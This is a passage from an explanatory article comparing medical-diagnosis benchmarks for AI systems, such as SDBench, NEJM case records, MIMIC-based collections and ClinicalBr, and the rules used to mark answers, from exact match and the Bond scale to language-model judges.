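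The worst case is unlikely, because it requires every wrong label to favour the same system. MAI-DxO and the plain model both run on o3, so they probably give similar answers on most mislabelled cases. Chance adds a comparable amount of uncertainty, since a score near 80% on 304 cases has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. Adding more cases would shrink that margin but would not reduce the error from wrong labels.

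Label errors can also make a very high score suspicious. If 5% of the published diagnoses are wrong, a system that is always right will score 95%. To score 98%, a system would have to repeat the published mistake in at least 3% of the cases, perhaps because the records were in its training data.

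## How the main case collections differ

The estimate that 2% to 5% of records name the wrong disease applies only to the Massachusetts General series. Researchers also test language models on journal quizzes, case reports from hundreds of other journals, invented patients and hospital charts. The correct answers are determined differently in each kind of collection, so a score of 80% on one isn't equivalent to 80% on another.

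The quizzes come from NEJM and from the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) and its sister journals. NEJM turns some of its case records into case challenges, in which readers pick the diagnosis from a list before the journal reveals it. NEJM's Image Challenge shows a picture with little or no text and offers five answers. The JAMA Clinical Challenge gives a short illustrated case and four options.

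Case reports are articles in which doctors describe a patient whose illness they found instructive. Many are free to copy, which makes large collections possible. MedCaseReasoning, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, has 14,489 cases. DiagnosisArena, also from 2025, has 1,113, drawn from ten prominent journals. VivaBench, described in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), turns reports from 260 journals into simulated oral exams. In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) introduced ClinicalBr, which has 2,892 Brazilian cases, each in both Portuguese and English.

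Teaching vignettes describe patients invented or adapted for students. NEJM Healer, the journal's teaching programme, supplies virtual patients of this kind. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits questions from the US medical licensing exam into 3,078 smaller problems, so that a model has to revise its assessment as findings arrive.

The chart collections are mostly on PhysioNet, an online library of medical data, and several draw on MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024), known as MIMIC-CDM, uses MIMIC-IV for a test on abdominal illness. PhysioNet also lists Microsoft's emergency cases, MIMIC-IV-Ext-SDBench. ER-Reason uses records of emergency patients from another large academic hospital.

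| Collection | Size and years | Basis of the recorded answer | Form of the answer | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM case records | 7,102 (1923–2025); SDBench uses 304 | Mostly tissue, culture or another decisive test | Free text or ranked list | Subscription; licence for SDBench's version | Unusual illnesses, no healthy patients |
| NEJM case challenges | 38 in a test of GPT-4 (2017–2023) | Same as the case records | One of six options | Journal website | Few cases; options give hints |
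| NEJM Image Challenge | 1,021 in CPC-Bench | Diagnosis from the doctors who sent the picture | One of five options | Journal website | Often tests recognition of a single picture |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 1,524 in one large test set (2013–2023) | Treating doctors' diagnosis, often with tissue | One of four options | Subscription | Many questions ask what to do next |
| MedCaseReasoning | 14,489 | Report authors' diagnosis | Free text | Open | Language models prepared the cases |
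| DiagnosisArena | 1,113 | Report authors' diagnosis | Free text or options | Open | Prominent journals favour unusual cases |
| VivaBench | Reports from 260 journals | Report authors' diagnosis, screened by clinicians | Questions, tests, then a diagnosis | Open | Reviewers filled gaps in the reports |
| ClinicalBr | 2,892 (2015–2024) | Report authors' diagnosis | Free text | Promised on acceptance of the paper | A model wrote the reference differentials |
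| NEJM Healer | 20 in the o1-preview study | Case writers' choice | Written reasoning at each stage | Subscription | Invented patients; scores near the maximum |
| ASCENT | 3,078 steps | Exam key and clinicians' annotations | A revised impression at each step | Source questions are public | Exam patients fit the textbook |
| MIMIC-CDM | 2,400 (2008–2019) | First diagnosis in the discharge summary | Free text after requesting tests | Approved researchers | Only four diseases |
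| MIMIC-IV-Ext-SDBench | 488, with 325 in published results (2011–2019) | Hospital chart; clinicians reviewed 71 | Free text after requesting tests | Approved researchers | Reviewers corrected 13 of 71 answers |
| ER-Reason | 3,437 patients (2022–2024) | Diagnosis codes and physician consensus | Decisions at several stages | Contributors vet each request | One hospital; codes can be coarse |

### Who wrote the answers and who checked them

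In the NEJM series, the discussant doesn't know the answer, and a separate department usually supplies it. In an ordinary case report, the doctors who treated the patient also decide the final diagnosis and write the article. Peer reviewers can question the diagnosis, but they rarely see the pathology slides. The strength of the evidence also varies between reports, since one diagnosis may be based on an autopsy and another on improvement with steroids. Diagnoses in ordinary case reports are probably wrong more often than those in the NEJM series, but any estimate of the difference would be a guess.

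An NEJM record also lets a researcher compare a model's answer with that of an expert discussant who worked from the same presentation. Ordinary case reports have no discussant, and their only human answer comes from people who already knew how the illness turned out, so researchers have to recruit new doctors for any comparison.

The journals also vary. Cureus, an open-access journal, supplied 226 of VivaBench's cases, more than three times as many as any other. Clinicians screened the reports for accuracy, difficulty and educational value, and corrected inaccuracies, inconsistencies and missing information by hand. Such a review can catch a laboratory value that contradicts the diagnosis but not a misread biopsy, because the reviewer has only the article. Filling in missing details is also risky. A reviewer who knows that the patient had hantavirus may add findings typical of hantavirus,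 which would make the case easier to diagnose than the real one was.

ClinicalBr relied more on software. Souza and colleagues found 7,177 articles in SciELO, an open-access library of Latin American journals. Filtering by year and article type and removing duplicates left 3,452. A language model then selected the reports about diagnosis or treatment, and a second filter removed those about more than one patient. The reference diagnosis comes from the paper, but another language model generated the reference differential from the full case. A low score on the differential task may therefore mean only that the tested model's list differs from the other model's.

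For recommended tests, Souza and colleagues count the tests documented in the report, 6.6 per case on average. A sensible test that the doctors didn't order therefore counts as a mistake. No model reached 0.10 on F1, the measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. CPC-Bench marks the choice of tests much more leniently, which helps explain o3's 98% there. (The ClinicalBr paper's own figures conflict here. Its main table has models doing slightly better in Portuguese, while its discussion of the task has three of the four doing better in English.)

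A teaching vignette avoids most of these doubts about the answer because the writer chooses the patient's diagnosis. The writer can still make the case unrealistic, usually by including too many of the expected signs and too few irrelevant ones. Brodeur and colleagues graded o1-preview's written reasoning on 20 NEJM Healer cases, at four stages each, and 78 of the 80 answers got full marks, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model.

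### How 488 emergency admissions became a test

Microsoft's emergency cases come from *MIMIC-IV-ED*, a database of about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel between 2011 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). Microsoft's set, MIMIC-IV-Ext-SDBench, contains 488 cases, or about one stay in 870. According to Libnanews, the selected patients entered the hospital through the emergency department, had an identifiable complaint and left with a final diagnosis. The researchers excluded patients who went straight to intensive care.

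Each rule has a practical reason, since a test of diagnosis needs an initial complaint and a final diagnosis. Together, though, the rules exclude people whom doctors sent home, people who left without an explanation for their symptoms, and many of the sickest. So although the 488 patients are more ordinary than NEJM's, they are not a representative sample of those seen in an emergency department.

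According to the PhysioNet entry, each case contains an opening vignette, a discharge summary, the names of tests and a diagnosis. Libnanews reports that 325 cases were used for the published evaluation and 163 were kept for development. On the project's web page, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues divide their collections into training, validation and test sets, and report results on the validation and test sets together. The 325 cases are therefore probably those two sets combined. Developers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a system, so a combined score may be slightly too high. A score for the test set alone would avoid this problem.

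The clinicians corrected 13 of the 71 diagnoses they reviewed (18%), but the sample is so small that the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%. If the other 254 cases in the published evaluation have the same 18% error rate, about 47 of them still have a wrong answer, which is 14% of all 325 cases.

An error rate of 14% in the emergency cases' answers could change how Microsoft's two collections compare. MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the NEJM cases and 80.3% on the emergency cases, according to IBTimes UK, so the two collections look about equally hard. If 3.5% of the NEJM answers are wrong, and the system's mistakes are independent of the errors in the answers, dividing each score by the share of correct answers gives a true accuracy of about 86% on the NEJM cases and 94% on the emergency cases. The emergency cases would then be considerably easier. If the system tends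 to repeat the charts' mistakes, its true accuracy on the emergency cases is lower than 94%, and the difference could disappear.

The reviewers could correct some mistakes more easily than others. If the chart is right but the benchmark extracted the wrong diagnosis from it, such as a patient's long-standing diabetes instead of the infection that brought them in, a careful reader can fix the error. If the hospital's doctors were wrong, a reviewer can tell only when the chart contains evidence against them, because the reviewers couldn't order a biopsy years later. Their corrections probably removed more extraction errors than misdiagnoses, so even the 71 reviewed answers are less certain than a tissue diagnosis.

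### Why a chart diagnosis is weaker than a biopsy but closer to ordinary care

A discharge diagnosis is what the doctors believed when the patient left. For example, a woman arrives with fever, a cough and a shadow on her chest X-ray. Doctors give her antibiotics, she improves, and the summary records pneumonia. But the cause might have been a small clot in the lung that was getting better anyway. Her doctors have no reason to keep looking, and if she falls ill again she may go to another hospital, so nobody will find out.

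Hospitals treat many patients whose cases NEJM would be unlikely to publish. Doctors diagnose heart failure, skin infections and flare-ups of lung disease mostly from the history, the examination and routine tests, so a benchmark that required tissue confirmation would exclude nearly all of these patients. Chart collections can include them, but their answer keys then partly record medical opinion. The accuracy of that opinion limits what the benchmark can measure, and a high score mostly shows that a system agrees with competent doctors.

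Charts also rarely contain a single answer. The toothpick patient's discharge summary might have listed sepsis, a perforated duodenum, aspiration pneumonia and heavy drinking, all of them correct. A benchmark has to use one or accept several. Hospital billing codes can also include conditions that no solver could infer from the data supplied. For example, an abnormal heart rhythm may have a code even though the heart tracing that revealed it isn't in the file.

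MIMIC-CDM reduces these problems by covering only appendicitis, inflamed gallbladder, pancreatitis and diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon). Hager and colleagues kept patients whose discharge summary listed one of the four first, and who had a recorded history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. Some of these diagnoses are unusually reliable for chart diagnoses. For example, a pathologist can check whether a removed appendix was inflamed. But a system that does well on four common diseases may do badly on the hundreds of others that cause abdominal pain, and developers who know the four diseases can tune a model to choose among them.

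ER-Reason covers a much wider range of patients and uses two kinds of reference answer. PhysioNet lists 25,174 notes on 3,437 patients seen between March 2022 and March 2024. For these patients, the benchmark compares final diagnoses by ICD-10 code, part of an international classification that hospitals also use for billing. A separate set tests how a model revises its assessment partway through a case. According to *ER Reason*, the project's guide to the data, physicians wrote 194 cases for this set, and two emergency physicians supplied 2,555 annotations. The model scores higher when its revisions match theirs. The annotations provide useful information about reasoning that a biopsy can't, but two physicians are a very small panel.

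### Who can repeat a test

Outside researchers need the cases to check a project's scores. The SDBench code is public, but using the NEJM cases requires a licence from the journal, and using the emergency cases requires PhysioNet's approval, training and a signed agreement. Nori and colleagues provide five invented NEJM-style cases that anyone can run. These are enough to test whether the software works but too few to measure accuracy, because one lucky guess would change the score by 20 percentage points.

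Privacy rules can also limit which models researchers test. Hager's team used only open models that it could run on its own computers, because the terms for MIMIC data at the time prohibited sending patient notes to an outside company's model. The team's early results therefore provide little evidence about the leading commercial models of the day. Case reports in open-access journals have no such restriction, so anyone can repeat a test on them, but model developers can also easily include them in training data.

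A few collections have stayed largely private. In 1994, researchers comparing four diagnostic programs wrote 105 cases based on real patients and never released them in full. Later studies have given some of these cases to language models, which are unlikely to have seen them in training, but outsiders can't inspect the cases for errors.

### The same model on different collections

The effect of a collection is clearest when the same model is tested on more than one. Buckley and colleagues found that o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of the NEJM cases in CPC-Bench. On SDBench, which draws on the same series, o3 solved 78.6%, even though it started with only two or three sentences about each patient. TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* reports that SDBench's cases run up to 2025, so the years covered largely overlap too.

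The most likely explanation is that o3 could learn more before answering on SDBench. CPC-Bench cuts off the case text before the discussant begins, so the decisive test is missing. SDBench gives the model less information at the start but lets it order that test, and the Gatekeeper will report a biopsy result if the case file contains one. The two benchmarks also mark answers differently. The higher score on SDBench may reflect how much easier it is to name a diagnosis after the pathologist has described the tissue. It doesn't show that o3 reasons better when it has to ask for information.

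A list of options makes a case easier as well. In 2023, Danish researchers gave GPT-4 38 of NEJM's case challenges, and it chose correctly in 57%. When another team gave it 70 full conferences and no options, its first choice was right in 39%. Some of that gap comes from guessing. If a model knows the answer in a share k of cases and picks at random among m options in the rest, then

expected score = k + (1 − k) ÷ m

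With six options, a model that could identify the answer in about 48% of cases and guessed at random in the rest would score 57%. The remaining gap of 9 points could come from the options, since a model may pick a disease from a list even if it would not have named it unprompted. The gap could also be due to chance, because a score on 38 cases has a margin of error of about 16 points.

Sets made from case reports can differ just as much. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, scored about 18% on DiagnosisArena and 61.5% on the English version of ClinicalBr. Both sets draw on published reports and ask for a diagnosis in free text. DiagnosisArena's cases come from more selective journals, but the two sets also use different instructions and graders, so the scores can't show how much of the 43-point gap is due to harder cases.

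ClinicalBr can separate the effect of language from the effect of the patients, because each case exists in both languages. All four models diagnosed better in English:

- DeepSeek-R1 fell from 61.5% in English to 54.1% in Portuguese.
- OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 63.9% to 55.8%.
- Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model trained further on Portuguese text, fell from 54.1% to 43.4%.
- MedGemma, Google's open medical model, fell from 52.3% to 40.1%.

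Souza and colleagues think the models retrieve medical facts more easily in English, the language of most of their medical training text, than in Portuguese, but reason roughly equally well in both. The treatment-plan results partly support this explanation, since the difference between languages nearly vanished when three language-model judges scored the plans instead of one. But the treatment task gives the model the diagnosis, so it removes the step on which models did worst in Portuguese. A hospital in Rio de Janeiro would still have reason to subtract several points from an English score.

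In the same set, every model did at least as well on the 219 tropical cases as on the whole collection, although Souza and colleagues had expected models to struggle with illnesses that are rare in English-speaking countries. In Portuguese, Sabiá-4 got 51.3% of the tropical cases right, compared with 43.4% overall. This is partly because "tropical" here includes 71 cases of tuberculosis, which medical textbooks everywhere cover at length. Only 7 cases are schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and 12 are leishmaniasis of the skin, which sandflies spread. With so few of each, the average is weak evidence of how a model would handle diseases that doctors see in the Amazon but not in Boston.

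## How an AI's answer is marked against a single confirmed diagnosis

Researchers have no agreed rule for what counts as a correct answer, so a program can score very differently on two tests that use the same cases and confirmed diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues report three scores for the same o1-preview answers to 143 NEJM cases. The program's first choice was right in 52% of cases, its list included the right diagnosis in 78.3%, and its list included at least a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis in 97.9%.

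### From exact wording to the Bond scale

The simplest rule is exact match, in which a computer compares the program's answer with the published diagnosis letter by letter. Nobody's opinion affects the result, but exact match would reject "Hodgkin's disease" where the record has "Hodgkin lymphoma", another name for the same illness. It suits multiple-choice quizzes but hardly works for free text.

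When an AI answers in free text, researchers usually ask a person or a language model whether its diagnosis and the confirmed one mean the same disease. AMIE's developers used a language model, as described in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). They split each of AMIE's lists into up to ten separate diagnoses and asked Med-PaLM 2, another Google model, to reply "y" or "n" to whether each one matched the confirmed diagnosis. They calculated top-1 and top-10 accuracy from these replies.

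Med-PaLM 2 received two short diagnosis names and no information about the patient, so it could not determine how much detail mattered in that case. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about whether a diagnosis is specific enough. They think this probably explains why their results differed from those of an earlier team that used some of the same cases.

The Bond scale, which W. F. Bond and colleagues published in 2012 to evaluate diagnosis programs, gives partial credit. A marker reads the whole list and gives it one score:

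- 5 if the list includes the correct diagnosis
- 4 if it includes something very close but not exact
- 3 if it includes something closely related that might have helped
- 2 if it includes something related that probably wouldn't have helped
- 0 if nothing on it is related

The usual version of the scale has no score of 1, but McDuff and colleagues give the bottom category a 1 instead of a 0. Rank does not affect the score, so a list gets a 5 whether the right diagnosis is first or tenth.

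Researchers must choose a cut-off to turn Bond scores into a percentage. Brodeur and colleagues counted only scores of 5 to get 78.3%, and scores of 3 or higher to get 97.9%. When they compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 shared cases, they counted 4s and 5s, which gave o1-preview 88.6%. They also counted 4s and 5s for their emergency patients, so those results aren't directly comparable with the 78.3%.

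Physicians don't always give the same list the same Bond score. Brodeur and colleagues' two markers agreed on 120 of the 143 NEJM lists (84%) but on only 496 of the 911 lists for emergency patients (54%). In the AMIE study, specialists gave 54% of AMIE's lists a score of 5, although the top-10 accuracy of the same lists was 59%.

### The SDBench Judge

A solver on SDBench gives one final diagnosis, and a language model called the Judge compares it with the published one. The Judge runs on o3 and has access to the whole case file. It uses a rubric written by physicians that covers the core disease, its cause, its location in the body, and how specific and complete the answer is.

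| Score | What the answer is like | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the published diagnosis or more specific, with no wrong or unrelated additions | Yes |
| 4 | Right core disease, but a minor detail is missing or slightly wrong; treatment would hardly change | Yes |
| 3 | Right general category, but with a major error or an unrelated extra diagnosis; tests or outlook would change | No |
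| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance; would misdirect the investigation | No |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; would probably lead to harmful care | No |

Nori and colleagues set the threshold at 4 because they expect treatment to be largely the same for scores of 4 and above. In their example, one doctor diagnoses an infected heart valve as "bacterial endocarditis" and another as "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", but both may treat the patient identically.

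That is plausible in the first hours, when doctors give antibiotics that work against several kinds of bacteria. Once a culture has identified the bacterium, they usually choose a drug that suits it. A solver who could have ordered the culture and still left out the bacterium arguably deserves a 3. The treatment test is sensible, but its result depends on which stage of the illness the marker considers, and it can change when new drugs appear.

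To check the Judge, Microsoft's own physicians marked 112 diagnoses. Half were the answers that the most accurate version of MAI-DxO gave to the 56 test cases, and half were human doctors' answers to the same cases. The physicians' marks differed from the Judge's on five answers, and on four of them the physicians thought the Judge's mark was too strict. Nori and colleagues report agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.70 for the AI's answers and 0.87 for the doctors'.

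Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If two markers each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The lower kappa for the AI's answers may look like a sign that the Judge was worse at marking them, but it probably just reflects how many of them were right. Suppose the Judge passed 49 of MAI-DxO's 56 answers and the physicians passed the same 49 and three more. They agreed on 53 of 56, or 94.6%. The agreement expected by chance is

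(49/56 × 52/56) + (7/56 × 4/56) = 82.1%

so kappa is (0.946 − 0.821) ÷ (1 − 0.821), or 0.70. For the human answers, suppose the Judge and the physicians each passed nine of 56 and disagreed about two. Observed agreement is then 96.4%, chance agreement is 73.0%, and kappa is 0.87.

These counts are a reconstruction, but they reproduce both published kappas and the five disagreements. If they are right, the Judge was almost equally reliable on both sets. Its strictness lowered MAI-DxO's score by about 5 points and left the doctors' total unchanged, so it didn't create the AI's lead.

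In a more extreme example, Brodeur and colleagues' two physicians agreed when scoring 87% of o1-preview's plans for the next test, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly every plan got full marks, which made chance agreement very high.

### Matching medical concepts

Le Bronnec and Yokota (August 2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, describe a method of marking answers without a judge. They use the 302 NEJM cases from the AMIE study, each with a differential written by a physician. They translate every diagnosis in the differential into codes from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a catalogue that groups different names for the same medical concept. Adding the code for the final diagnosis gives each case a target of 2 to 19 codes, with a median of 8.

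The model being tested lists up to seven diagnoses and uses a search tool to find a code for each. A program compares these codes with the reference codes. Precision is the share of the model's codes that match a reference code, and coverage is the share of the reference codes that the model finds.

The model attempts each case several times. Precision describes a typical single attempt, while the main coverage score pools five attempts and counts each reference code once, however often the model finds it.

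This method treats synonyms fairly, and the same codes always get the same score. However, the confirmed diagnosis counts for no more than any other code, so the coverage score measures the breadth of a model's answer better than its correctness. In a case with eight codes, a model that found the other seven but missed the confirmed diagnosis would get 87.5% for coverage, while a model that named only the confirmed diagnosis would get 12.5%.

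An answer gets credit only if its code matches the code for the confirmed diagnosis, so a close but inexact answer gets none. The model codes its own answers, so it can also lose marks by choosing the wrong code for the right disease. Six of the 302 final diagnoses had no suitable code, so no answer could get credit for them.

### One case under each rule

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) includes an NEJM case in which a 63-year-old man came to the hospital with fever, cough and loss of vision. The published diagnosis was "disseminated infection with hypervirulent Klebsiella pneumoniae", meaning an unusually aggressive strain of a common bacterium had spread through his body.

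Suppose three programs each give one answer:

- A: "Hypervirulent *Klebsiella pneumoniae* infection, spread to several organs"
- B: "Disseminated *Klebsiella pneumoniae* infection"
- C: "Disseminated bacterial infection"

The table applies each rule to these invented answers. The last row assumes the case has eight reference codes, including one for *Klebsiella pneumoniae* infection of any strain.

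| Rule | A | B | C | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |
| Yes-or-no match, strict marker | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 33% |
| Yes-or-no match, lenient marker | Right | Right | Wrong | 67% |
| Bond scale, only 5 counts | 5 | 4 | 3 | 33% |
| Bond scale, 4 and 5 count | 5 | 4 | 3 | 67% |
| Bond scale, 3 and above count | 5 | 4 | 3 | 100% |
| SDBench Judge, 4 and 5 count | 5 | 4 | 3 | 67% |
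| Concept coverage | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8% |

Some of these marks are debatable. Answer B gets a 4 from the Judge if doctors would treat any disseminated *Klebsiella* infection in much the same way, but a 3 if knowing the strain would make them search for hidden abscesses. A 3 would lower the overall score to 33%.

Top-1 and top-10 accuracy are the same here because each program gave only one answer. If program C had also listed program A's diagnosis in eighth place, it would have been right under top-10 accuracy and earned a 5 on the Bond scale, but still been wrong under top-1. SDBench would have marked only its final choice.

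A real answer to this case is even harder to mark. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening words, its third suggestion was an infection inside the eye caused by bacteria in the blood, "e.g., Staphylococcus aureus or Klebsiella pneumoniae". Their automated marker, PrecepTron, an open language model they trained to imitate physicians' scores, gave the list a 5, and Buckley and colleagues count the suggestion as the exact diagnosis. But GPT-5 named the right bacterium only as one of two examples, and the two bacteria often need different antibiotics, so a 3 from the SDBench Judge would also be defensible.

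### Long lists and double diagnoses

A longer list has more chances to include the right answer. Buckley and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 50 recent NEJM cases, giving it at most about the first 40 words of each. It listed the right diagnosis in its top ten in 42% of cases, in its top three in 14% and first in 12%. Two-thirds of the correct diagnoses in its top ten were therefore ranked fourth or lower. A list of ten may remind a doctor of a possible diagnosis, but it also contains at least nine wrong ones.

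McDuff and colleagues checked whether list length had favoured AMIE, which gave ten diagnoses per case while the doctors gave a median of six. They cut AMIE's list in each case to the length of the doctor's. Its accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 59.1% for the full lists, so its lead over the doctors was evidently not due to longer lists. A shortened list can't contain more right answers than the full one, so the small rise presumably comes from differences in marking.

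Cases with two diagnoses cause a different problem. One NEJM patient, a 19-year-old woman, had anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain, and a malignant mixed germ-cell tumour. GPT-5's first suggestion was the encephalitis associated with an ovarian teratoma, which is also a germ-cell tumour but is usually benign. PrecepTron gave the answer a 5.

Under SDBench's rubric, the score would depend on whether the missing part was minor. Mistaking a cancer for a tumour that is usually benign would change the treatment, so a 3 seems more appropriate. Marking the two diagnoses separately would be clearer, since the program would get full credit for the encephalitis and partial credit or none for the tumour. Separate marks would also help with partly correct answers to the toothpick case.

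### Reasonable mistakes and dangerous ones

When researchers withhold the decisive test, even a solver that reasons perfectly may score well below 100% on top-1 accuracy. If the available findings make one disease 60% likely and another 40% likely, the best possible solver will name the first and be wrong in 40% of such cases. In Case 18-2025, MAI-DxO's first hypothesis, IgG4-related disease, was sensible, but the system would have failed the case if it had stopped there.

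Some benchmarks give credit for alternative diagnoses. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a language model labels each diagnosis exact, acceptable or unmatched by comparing it with a reference list and a rubric for that case. The model is instructed not to accept a diagnosis just because it is "generically clinically plausible". This stops programs from earning marks for any plausible guess, but a good diagnosis also earns nothing if the people who wrote the reference didn't think of it. Le Bronnec and Yokota acknowledge the same limitation in their own method.

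In the AMIE study, specialists judged how complete each list of possible diagnoses was, and found that 55% of AMIE's lists contained every reasonable candidate. A specialist can recognise a good alternative that isn't in the reference, but researchers have to recruit one for every case.

None of the main rules penalises confidence in a wrong answer. On SDBench, scores of 1, 2 and 3 all count as failures, so an answer that would probably lead to harmful care costs no more than a near miss. A program that is certain of the wrong disease also loses no more than one that names it tentatively. The Brier score, a standard way to assess forecasts, would separate the two:

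penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the probability the program gave its diagnosis and the outcome, which is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. A program that was 95% sure of a wrong diagnosis gets a penalty of 0.90, while one that was 40% sure gets 0.16. Testers could apply this scoring method to MAI-DxO without much extra work, because one member of its simulated panel already keeps a list of the three most likely diseases with their probabilities.

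Marking can also fail to detect that an answer leaves out a dangerous condition. A 70-year-old woman in Buckley and colleagues' set had a racing heart and fatigue. She turned out to have an abnormal opening between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a potentially fatal complication of an earlier procedure to treat an irregular heartbeat. From the first few words of the case, GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid with an irregular heartbeat, and two other rhythm disorders. PrecepTron gave this list a score of 5.

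This looks like a plain error, though Buckley and colleagues call it a borderline judgement that may reflect lenient marking by the physicians whose scores trained the model. The list shares only the irregular heartbeat with the published diagnosis, and a doctor who relied on it could easily miss the emergency. Brodeur and colleagues' count of "cannot-miss" diagnoses is a better check for such omissions. Concept coverage could also detect them if dangerous diseases carried more weight, but it currently counts every code equally.

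### When a language model does the marking

Physicians are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of answers, so most large studies use language models instead. These models can work very well when the decision is simply right or wrong. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) compared an AI judge with three senior physicians who checked each diagnosis independently. The AI judge matched the physicians' consensus every time, while individual physicians matched it 92.67% of the time on average.

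Finer scales are harder to apply consistently. Buckley and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 apply the Bond scale to the same answers to NEJM cases. On average, Claude gave 71% of the maximum mark, Gemini 77% and GPT-5 80%, while physicians gave 88%. Replacing the physicians with Claude could therefore lower a system's average by 17 points with no change in its answers. Researchers can't correct for this by adding 17 points to all of Claude's marks, because on emergency cases Claude gave higher marks than the physicians (82% against 78%).

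PrecepTron agreed with physicians on 92% of the NEJM answers, as often as the physicians agreed with one another. But Buckley and colleagues count two Bond scores as agreeing if they are within a point. A 4 and a 5 therefore agree, even though only the 5 counts as right under the strictest cut-off.

An AI judge's agreement with experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that AI judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one of those studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. A second human panel can match the first less closely than an AI jury does. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the correlation with the main expert panel's diagnosis scores was 0.68 for a jury of AI models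 and 0.40 for a second human panel, though the second panel marked only 30 cases.

A judge might also favour answers from a model that resembles it. This could happen in SDBench, where the Judge and the best versions of MAI-DxO all run on o3. A preference for its own writing style probably matters little when the answer is a few words long, but a shared error is more worrying. If o3 wrongly treats two diseases as the same, MAI-DxO could answer with one and the Judge could mark it correct when the confirmed diagnosis is the other.

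The evidence that AI judges favour their own answers is weak so far. Buckley and colleagues had each of three AI models mark answers from all three, and found no consistent preference for the judge's own answers. McDuff and colleagues compared AMIE with GPT-4 using AMIE, GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 as judges, and all three gave similar results. Microsoft's physicians thought the Judge was too lenient on at most one of the 112 answers they checked.

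AI judges can still be lenient as a group, and their agreement won't reveal a bias they share. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four AI judges on the safety of open-ended medical answers rather than on diagnoses. All four approved more answers than the stricter of two independent clinicians, by 14 to 32 percentage points, though the difference was smaller against the more lenient clinician.

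### Comparisons that another rule would change

A few published comparisons include enough detail to show how a different marking rule would affect the scores. The third row compares two freely downloadable models, using the settings that scored best on precision and on coverage.

| Comparison | Under one rule | Under another |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE and GPT-4, 70 cases | Top-1: GPT-4 slightly ahead | Top-2 and longer lists: AMIE ahead |
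| Doctors using AMIE and doctors using search | Top-1: 25.2% and 24.3% | Top-10: 51.8% and 44.5% |
| GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.6-27B | Precision: 27.1% and 19.6% | Coverage after five attempts: 29.2% and 35.8% |

GPT-4's small lead over AMIE on top-1 accuracy was not statistically significant, so the two were probably about equal at naming one disease, while AMIE was better at producing a list of possible diagnoses. The comparison between AMIE and a search engine as aids to doctors matters more for practice. AMIE seems clearly more helpful when measured by top-10 accuracy, but its advantage nearly disappears under top-1. Doctors who used AMIE also wrote slightly longer lists, averaging 7.6 diagnoses rather than 6.9, which may account for some of the difference. AMIE seems to have helped doctors think of the right disease more than it helped them choose it.

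Le Bronnec and Yokota's results depend even more on the marking rule. They ran four models in 24 configurations, and none of the five configurations with the highest precision was among the five with the highest coverage. A hospital that wants a few reliable suggestions should therefore choose a different model from one that wants a broad range of ideas.

The gaps between AI systems in Microsoft's comparisons are also small enough for the marking to matter. With no limit on its spending, MAI-DxO solved 81.9% of the SDBench cases and o3 alone 78.6%, a difference of ten cases out of 304. In the newer version of the study, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, about 13 cases behind MAI-DxO. The Judge and the physicians disagreed on 5 of 112 answers, and at that rate they would disagree on about 14 of each system's 304.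 Most of those disagreements would probably cancel out, as errors in the published diagnoses do, but a slightly stricter or looser threshold could still change which system scores higher.

Marking errors are much less likely to explain MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over doctors, who, according to IBTimes UK, scored 36.1% in the newer study. Errors could account for the whole lead only if the Judge had wrongly marked more than 140 of the 304 cases in the AI's favour.

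## What the write-up gives away

A case may be easier to solve on paper than it was in the hospital, and fair marking can't show whether it was. The doctors who prepare a case for a conference usually know the diagnosis, even though the discussant doesn't, and they have to cut days or weeks of notes down to a few pages. Their choices about what to include may help a reader guess the answer.

### How hindsight shapes a case

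A week in hospital can produce hundreds of test results, most of which have nothing to do with the final diagnosis. A writer who knows the diagnosis can tell which results matter and tends to keep those. The writer also decides which normal results to mention and where to put each finding. In the toothpick case, doctors who inspected the scans closely saw an unusual bridge of soft tissue. A radiologist reading the same scans on the first night might have missed it, or listed it among several minor oddities.

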